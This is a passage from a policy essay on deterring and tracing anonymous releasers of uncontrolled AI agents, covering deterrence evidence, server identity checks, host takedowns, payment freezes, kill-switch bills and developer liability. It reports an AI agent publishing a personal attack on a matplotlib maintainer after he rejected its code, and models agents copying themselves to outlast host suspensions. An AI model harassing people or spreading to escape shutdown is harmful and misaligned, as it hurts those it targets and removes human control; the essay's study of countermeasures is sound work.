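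The results also depend on the statistical method. Carson's earlier dissertation, *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, found increases after the legislation when it modeled how often incidents occurred, but a decrease when it modeled the risk of another attack. Carson and her colleagues separately interviewed 25 activists, who seemed to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of illegal protest carefully. The researchers did not choose the activists at random, and people who agree to discuss illegal protest may be unusually thoughtful about it.

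### Backlash in Northern Ireland and Israel

Punishment can also make political violence worse. *Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) uses data from 1969 to 1992 to estimate how the risk of a new attack changed after each of six British actions against republican groups, which wanted Northern Ireland to join the Irish Republic. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance summarises the results.

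| British action | Risk of further attacks |
|---|---|
| Falls Road curfew (1970) | No clear change |
| Internment: detaining nearly 2,000 suspects (from 1971) | Rose |
| Operation Motorman: a surge of more than 30,000 troops (1972) | Fell |
| Treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals and putting local police in charge of security (from the mid-1970s) | Rose |
| Loughgall ambush (1987) | No clear change |
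| Shooting of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar (1988) | Rose |

Fear of punishment may explain little of the one success, Operation Motorman. Soldiers occupied neighbourhoods that the IRA had controlled, which made attacks harder to organise. The policy of treating prisoners as ordinary criminals gave the IRA much publicity. In 1981 republican prisoners went on hunger strike against it, and voters elected one of them, Bobby Sands, to the British Parliament shortly before he died. The estimates cover only six actions in a conflict that was changing for many other reasons, so they cannot show that each action caused the change that followed.

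Dugan and Chenoweth studied far more events. They identified thousands of Israeli government actions in Reuters news reports from June 1987 to December 2004 and rated them on a scale from full concessions to deadly force. They compared each month's actions with the number of Palestinian attacks the following month, using data on 1,208 attacks. Because governments react to violence, they also accounted for attacks in the previous four months.

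"Moving Beyond Deterrence", a 2012 study of Israeli actions towards Palestinians, found no period in which repressive actions as a whole reduced attacks. Its estimates for the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, imply that attacks rose by about 2 per cent the month after each extra repressive action. They fell by about 5 per cent the month after each extra conciliatory action, such as lifting a curfew or agreeing to talks. In earlier years, attacks rose after a few conciliatory actions and fell only after a larger number. Israel took at least one repressive action every month, so the data cannot show what conciliation alone would have achieved.

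In *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, Alimi and Maney (2022) repeated part of Dugan and Chenoweth's study using mainly declassified security records and found no support for the benefits of conciliation. They argue that news reports are misleading because governments publicise their concessions and try to hide repression. But their records cover only 1987 to 1992, and Dugan and Chenoweth's clearest result came from the Second Intifada, which began in 2000.

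A fair trial for one person who released an agent probably would not cause this kind of backlash. In both conflicts, harsh measures affected many people who had attacked nobody, and armed groups depended on those people for recruits and shelter. Punishing everyone who shares open-weight models would be a closer parallel and might turn some experimenters into ideologues, although nobody has tested this.

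### What committed people still have to lose

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2024, first published in 2006) argues that governments give up on deterrence too easily. Critics say that terrorists are irrational and too committed to fear punishment, and that states cannot find them. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that people need only pay some attention to costs and benefits to be deterred, not be perfectly rational. They also argue that a major attack needs many people, some of whom are much less committed than the attackers. A financier, for example, may support the cause but not want to risk losing a house for it.

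They also recommend punishing early steps towards an attack. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 and their associates spent about five years recruiting people and arranging money, visas and flying lessons. At each stage, a person weighs the expected penalty against the value of success multiplied by its probability. Suppose an ideologue values success at $1 million. When they first look for a server, they see a 4 per cent chance of success, worth $40,000. Once the agent is ready, they see a 60 per cent chance, worth $600,000. An expected penalty of $50,000 would deter them at the beginning but not at the end.

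Even people who would die for a cause may hold back to protect it. Trager and Zagorcheva describe how the United States and the Philippines accommodated some of the political goals of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The group stood to lose those gains if it cooperated with al-Qaida. Someone who wants AI agents to have legal independence might similarly refrain from a release that could provoke a ban on open-weight models.

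Threatening an ideologue's cause works only if restraint protects that cause. Trager and Zagorcheva stress that every deterrent threat contains an offer to leave people alone if they comply. If the government will ban the models anyway, or if a stranger's release is likely to provoke the ban, the ideologue gains nothing by holding back. The threat also fails against a destroyer whose wishes are the exact opposite of everyone else's, because there is nothing to offer. An ideologue might also wait and release a more capable model instead, although the delay would give investigators more time.

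### Stopping people who are not afraid

Some people will go ahead whatever the penalty, so the police have to learn of their plans in time to stop them. Paul Gill and colleagues studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that in about 64 per cent of cases, the person had told friends or relatives what they intended to do. Acquaintances also reported the Sasser worm's creator, but only after its release. Warnings may be less common than these cases suggest, because people who tell nobody are less likely to be caught and studied.

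A warning helps only if the police can act on it. If a release is not a crime, they may have no grounds to arrest someone who has built an uncontrolled agent and rented a server but not yet started the agent. An offence that covered attempts would allow an arrest and a search at that point, even if the threat of punishment did not deter the person. American judges can also detain some defendants before trial when no bail conditions would keep the public safe. Detention prevents a person from releasing another agent but does not stop one already running. It also requires much better evidence than a boast on a forum, which may come from someone who only wants to provoke a reaction and has no server.

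The threat of prison can deter helpers even when it means nothing to the person releasing an AI agent. Suppose someone who wants an agent to cause destruction offers a friend $500 to rent a server in the friend's name. If the friend sees a 1 per cent chance of a year in prison, and would pay $100,000 to avoid that year, the expected penalty is $1,000. That is more than the $500 offered, so the friend refuses. But releasing an agent may take only one or two helpers, and someone with a little technical skill may need none.

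Making the release likely to fail can discourage the person directly, which Trager and Zagorcheva call deterrence by denial. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how automated systems obtain computing resources, making fully automated activity more expensive, and checking that users of sensitive services are human. If such measures cut the destroyer's chance of success from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the expected gain would fall from $500,000 to $25,000. The ten-year sentence that previously had no effect would then deter them.

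Denial can also push people towards other crimes. Dugan and Chenoweth cite research showing that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but were followed by more hostage-taking. They also cite *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), a study of 1,101 attempted hijackings, as an example of how measures that deter ordinary criminals may not deter terrorists.

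A provocateur who wants attention may not mind if the agent fails. ChaosGPT, for example, achieved none of its goals but still drew a large audience. Suspending the account that publicises such an agent may be a better response than a well-publicised trial, at least if the agent has done no harm.

### One person instead of an organisation

Most of this evidence concerns groups, but a single person can release an agent. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that terrorist groups usually choose their methods rationally, though they do not claim this of every member. Groups also have leaders who can negotiate and members who can inform on one another, and a lone releaser has neither. On the other hand, a lone releaser who loses their nerve has no one to carry out the release in their place, as a group often would.

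Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, is a useful comparison because he worked alone and wanted to bring down industrial society. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. The risk of a death sentence did not stop him, and the FBI took 17 years to identify him. But he cared about publicity, and in 1995 he promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published his 35,000-word essay. *The Washington Post* printed it, and his brother, David, recognised the ideas and contacted the FBI through a lawyer.

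Kaczynski also cared about how a trial would make him look. He objected to his lawyers' plan to present him as mentally ill, which would have discredited his essay. In 1998 he pleaded guilty and received a life sentence. A trial he could have used to promote his ideas might have appealed to him more.

David Kaczynski hoped that turning in his brother would not lead to an execution, but prosecutors sought the death penalty until his brother pleaded guilty. Someone who suspects a brother or friend of preparing to release an AI agent may face a similar choice. A very severe sentence might make that person less willing to call the police, and if the releaser is working alone, the friend or relative may be the only other person who knows.

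## What can law do about anonymous releasers of open models?

A person who runs an open-weight model can keep their name from the model's developer, but usually not from everyone else they deal with. Police may find them through the company that rents them a server, a payment, or something they say online. Laws can make this more likely by requiring businesses to check who their customers are. The law can also sometimes be used to stop an agent even when nobody knows who released it.

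### The records that a downloaded model removes

Someone who uses an AI company's own service sends every instruction to that company's computers. The company can link them to an account, a payment card and an IP address, watch for signs of hacking, and close the account. American police can generally get the customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, and the instructions themselves with a warrant.

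A downloaded model runs without its developer's involvement. In the test case, the releaser copies the parameters to a rented server, which processes the instructions itself. The developer may have a record of the download, but thousands of other people downloaded the file too, and other websites often host copies.

Running a private copy of an open model also removes evidence of the releaser's state of mind. An AI company's logs could show whether a customer told an agent to earn money or to rob a bank. With a private copy, the instructions may exist only on the rented server, which the host may wipe when the prepaid time runs out.

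Other traces usually remain, because an agent has to contact other computers to achieve anything. Suppose the small company in the test case reports the break-in. The investigation might go like this:

1. The company's login records show the internet address of the agent's server.
2. Police ask the hosting company that owns the address for its customer's details.
3. The customer's payment leads them to a person.
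4. They find evidence that this person started the agent, such as messages to a friend.

If these steps succeeded 95, 80, 50 and 80 per cent of the time (invented figures), police would solve about 30 per cent of cases. A law that raised the third step's success rate to 80 per cent would increase the share of cases solved to about 49 per cent.

Online boasting can also identify someone when technical records do not, as it did with one of Mirai's creators. But few victims have a journalist who can spend months on their case, as the one at KrebsOnSecurity did.

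### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. It had proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Willison (2026), the agent was responding to a task labelled "good first issue", and Shambaugh closed the proposal. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions and that he had written up the task to help beginners learn.

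The agent answered with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. It was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent acted autonomously. It is weaker evidence that the agent decided to write the post, because a person could have asked for the post and left the agent alone for the other 58 hours.

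The agent's operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and claimed not to have requested the post or read it before publication. The operator usually sent the agent short messages, such as "Respond how you want." The agent also had written instructions to have strong opinions and push back against people who tried to intimidate it. The operator apologised, but had left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

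Shambaugh thinks the agent probably wrote the post on its own initiative. Most of the evidence for this comes from the operator, who had an obvious reason to play down their part. An AI company's full logs might have settled the question.

The operator has not publicly given a name, and refused to do so in a statement quoted on Hacker News, an online forum. A commenter there mentioned an amateur attempt to identify them, but nobody appears to have confirmed the result.

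Shambaugh called the agent untraceable, which is probably too strong. It had its own GitHub account and used models from several providers, so GitHub and those providers may have held records about its operator. Shambaugh could have sued the unknown operator for defamation and asked a court to order GitHub to hand over its records. But American courts often require evidence that such a claim has merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker, a rule associated with *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001). Shambaugh would have needed to point to a false statement of fact, because an insulting opinion is not defamation.

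The operator could switch this agent off, so it was poorly supervised rather than uncontrolled. A similar agent running entirely on a downloaded model would have left fewer records. The operator seems to have come forward because of publicity and because Shambaugh had invited them to contact him anonymously.

### What an anonymous person could run

The best open-weight models in 2026 were a few months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. *Open-weight models* collects estimates of the gap from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the UK AI Security Institute's measurements of the gap in hacking ability.

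| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. A full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost roughly $46.

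The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so it had narrowed by the time of AISI's report. Epoch AI's October figure does not show that it has widened again, because Epoch AI used different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3. AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match two closed models from April 2026, which were unusually large improvements. Kimi K3, a later Chinese open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

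A delay of a few months does little to stop someone who can wait. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Still, the models in these tests had been told to hack. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders watching them, so real companies may be harder to attack.

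The most capable open-weight models are too large for most home computers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year or less. Someone who wants to run the best open model will therefore usually have to rent a server, but may not need one if an older level of ability is enough.

### Identity checks by server hosts

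In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies collect and verify identifying details about their foreign customers, such as name, address, e-mail address, source of payment and IP address. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so cloud companies have no duty to follow the proposal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two presidential orders behind it, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. But the identity checks rest mainly on the other order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still finalize them.

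The proposed rule would be of limited use against the releaser in the test case. If the releaser were American, the host would only have to establish that they were not foreign. The reporting duty would not apply, because the releaser is running a finished model rather than training one.

A rule aimed at uncontrolled agents would have to cover domestic customers too. Congress could limit it to servers with the specialised chips that large models need, which would spare people who rent a cheap server for a family website. The limited rule would miss agents built on small models and wouldn't affect hosts in countries without such a rule, so, like a registry of agents, it would mostly identify careless people.

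### A duty to suspend a reported agent

A host can shut down an agent without knowing who released it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives hosts a reason to act on complaints, because a host that knows of illegal activity on its service and does not respond promptly can lose its protection from liability. American copyright law works similarly for pirated films and music. The United States has no general equivalent for servers that attack other computers, although hosts' contracts usually let them cut off customers who run such servers.

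Speed matters most if the agent copies itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that each copy sets up a new one every five days. If hosts suspend every copy after two days, each produces an average of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 new copies, and the agent dies out. Now suppose that a quarter of the copies are with hosts that ignore complaints and leave them running for 60 days. The average copy lasts

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 60 = 16.5 days

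and produces 3.3 new ones, so the number grows. Even fast action by most hosts would fail if the agent could easily find the others.

Hosts would also receive false complaints. For example, a shop might report a rival's sales agent as a hacker during a busy weekend. The host could restrict the server first, then contact the customer and restore service if the customer takes responsibility for the agent. An abandoned agent would have no one to take responsibility for it, but it might write the reply itself, so hosts would sometimes need to verify that a person had answered.

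The host should keep a copy of the server's contents when it suspends the agent. Deleting everything might stop the attack but would destroy the instructions that could show what the releaser intended. American police can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90, but they have to know which provider to ask.

### Payment controls

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States generally have to identify their customers. A releaser who moves money between a bank account and an agent's wallet may therefore leave a record with a company that knows their name. But an agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it directly on servers may never deal with such a company.

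Stablecoins, which are widely used tokens that a company promises to exchange for ordinary currency, are easier to stop than Bitcoin because the issuer can often freeze them. The GENIUS Act, a US law from 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. If the agent in the test case kept its $40,000 in such tokens, a court that knew the wallet's address could order the issuer to freeze them, and the agent could no longer use them to pay for servers. The small company would need a further order to receive any of the money.

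Sanctions law may be less useful. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain programs used by Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service. Nobody could alter or control those programs any longer, so the court held that they were not "property" under the law. An AI agent is different because it runs on a server that somebody owns. But Congress would be wise not to rely on a law about property if it wants to reach software that nobody controls.

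### Why shutdown orders do not reach private copies

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit its model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for failing to build the required kill switch.

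This could work for a hosted model, because every user depends on the company's servers. A government can quickly affect access to such a model. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic suspended both for all users because it could not check nationalities in real time. Anthropic restored them later that month, after the department lifted the restrictions.

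The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies that other people run. Z.ai could remove GLM-5.2 from its own website, but a copy on a rented server would keep running. A built-in off switch would not solve this, because people who have a model's parameters can change them. According to AISI, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model once they release it.

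The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies and models the bill covers. Even if it included open-weight developers, they would still have no way to shut down the models they had released.

An order to the server's host would be more useful, if the authorities know where the agent is. Judges can also authorise the FBI to remove malicious software from other people's computers. In January 2025 the bureau announced that it had deleted a program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers in this way. It could do so because French investigators had gained access to the server that controlled PlugX, and because PlugX had a command for deleting itself. An uncontrolled agent may have no such server or command, and an American warrant does not authorise deletions in other countries.

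### Should developers pay for what strangers do with open models?

Since the releaser may never be found, victims have a reason to sue the model's developer, who is easier to identify. The case for allowing such suits starts with foreseeability. If a developer's own tests show that its model can break into company networks, the developer can foresee that someone might use it to do so. The developer would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that this person's act was a superseding cause.

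Care before release is also more valuable when the release can't be undone. Suppose, with invented figures, that another month of testing costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a serious flaw from 2 to 1 per cent. With a hosted model, the developer could correct the flaw after the first attacks and limit the damage to $50 million. The extra testing would save an expected $500,000, which is less than it costs. With an open-weight model, the attacks could continue until they had done $500 million in damage. The same testing would save an expected $5 million, so a reasonable developer would do it.

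Courts are cautious about blaming a manufacturer for a customer's crime. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. Knowing that some dealers broke the law was not enough. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a federal law shields gun makers, but not AI developers, from many suits. An open-weight developer is further from the crime than a gun maker, because it may have no contact with the person who downloads its model.

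Causation may be a bigger obstacle. If the agent in the test case could have stolen the same password using a model from the previous year, the new model made no difference to the small company's loss. The company would have a better claim if no other model could have found the weakness that let the agent in.

Opponents of liability also argue that it would deprive people of useful models. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its computers without sending patients' records to an AI company, and researchers can examine the model's parameters directly, as some AISI staff do. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the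 same article, calls that overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, against which an American court judgment may be difficult to enforce. Liability in the United States could discourage American developers while releasers could still download GLM or Kimi. This is a good reason to doubt that liability would keep dangerous models from anonymous people, but it does not excuse an American company that skips obvious tests.

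A narrower rule would make developers liable if they failed to test a highly capable model for dangerous abilities, or released it despite results that a reasonable developer would have acted on. They would not be liable merely because a stranger committed a crime. Developers could also delay publishing such a model so that software makers have time to fix weaknesses already found using closed models. The releaser would still be anonymous but would be using an older, less capable model.

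### When the evidence or the releaser is abroad

The server, the victim and the releaser may be in three different countries. The Budapest Convention gives police in about 80 countries a way to work together, and it seems to have reduced some computer attacks in countries that enforced it fully. Each country has a 24-hour contact point and can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. Preservation matters because a formal request can take many months, and a host may delete its login records much sooner.

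A second protocol to the convention, opened for signature in 2022, would let investigators ask a company in another member country directly for a subscriber's name. That could help when an internet address leads to a foreign host. Countries have to join the protocol separately from the main convention.

The newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could cover countries that have not joined the Budapest Convention, including Russia and China. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it, which does not appear to have happened yet.

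Neither convention requires countries to outlaw the release of an uncontrolled agent. Both require countries to criminalise intentional unauthorised access, so, like the CFAA, they are weak against a releaser who has no particular computer in mind. A country may also refuse to help if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, much as the extradition treaty protected Onel de Guzman.

If countries create a release offence, its maximum sentence will affect how much help they can get from other countries. The UN convention provides for sharing electronic evidence about "serious crimes", meaning those with a maximum of at least four years in prison. The Budapest Convention's extradition rules generally require a maximum of at least one year in both countries. A six-month maximum might therefore be adequate for prosecuting a careless hobbyist at home but too low for extraditing one from abroad.

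Wider cooperation also has dangers. Human rights groups and technology companies have criticised the UN convention because governments could use it to pursue journalists, dissidents or security researchers. An authoritarian state might treat it as a cybercrime when a critic uses an agent to publish anonymously. Countries can refuse some requests for cooperation on human rights grounds, but they would need to be willing to do so.

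### Rewards and leniency

A reward like the one Microsoft paid in the Sasser case might lead someone to identify an anonymous releaser, but it can also encourage amateurs to accuse the wrong person. Paying only after a conviction reduces that risk.

The releaser may be the best source of information about the agent. In the test case, the releaser cannot stop the agent but may know which host it started with, its wallet address, which accounts it uses and what they told it to do. Police could use this information to ask the host, the stablecoin issuer and other gatekeepers to cut the agent off. Much of the information will be out of date if the agent has been moving between servers for six months, so people who come forward early should get the most generous treatment.

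The terms for confessing need care, because someone could plan to release an agent, take the profit and then confess. Suppose the releaser expects to gain $15,000 and sees a 5 per cent chance of a five-year sentence, which amounts to an expected penalty of $20,800. If the law let them keep the gain and pay a $3,000 fine for confessing, they could release the agent and still make $12,000. If they also had to give up the $15,000, confessing would cost them $18,000. They would then have no reason to release the agent, but if they had already released it, confessing would still cost less than the expected penalty for staying silent.

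In general, the total cost of confessing, L, must satisfy

B < L < p × S,

where B is the gain and p × S is the expected penalty for staying silent. This is possible only when the threat of punishment is already strong enough to deter. If the chance of conviction is 1 per cent, silence costs about $4,200, and no offer that the releaser would accept can also take away a $15,000 gain. The authorities might reasonably make a cheap offer anyway, because that person was not deterred to begin with and stopping the agent may be worth more than punishing them. The danger is that the same offer would tempt people with less to gain.

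American competition law has had success with leniency. The U.S. Department of Justice promises not to prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess and cooperate. After it made this policy more generous in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members confess partly because they fear another member will confess first. Members of a group that built an agent together might feel the same pressure, but a person working alone would not.

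Someone who released an agent alone may still be willing to help stop it anonymously. Robert Morris anonymously sent out instructions for killing his worm, and the operator of MJ Rathbun explained and apologised without giving a name. A police contact point that accepted an agent's server and wallet addresses through a lawyer could get some agents stopped within hours. The police might never learn who had released them, which would be acceptable if the agent was about to attack a hospital but not if it was only writing rude blog posts.
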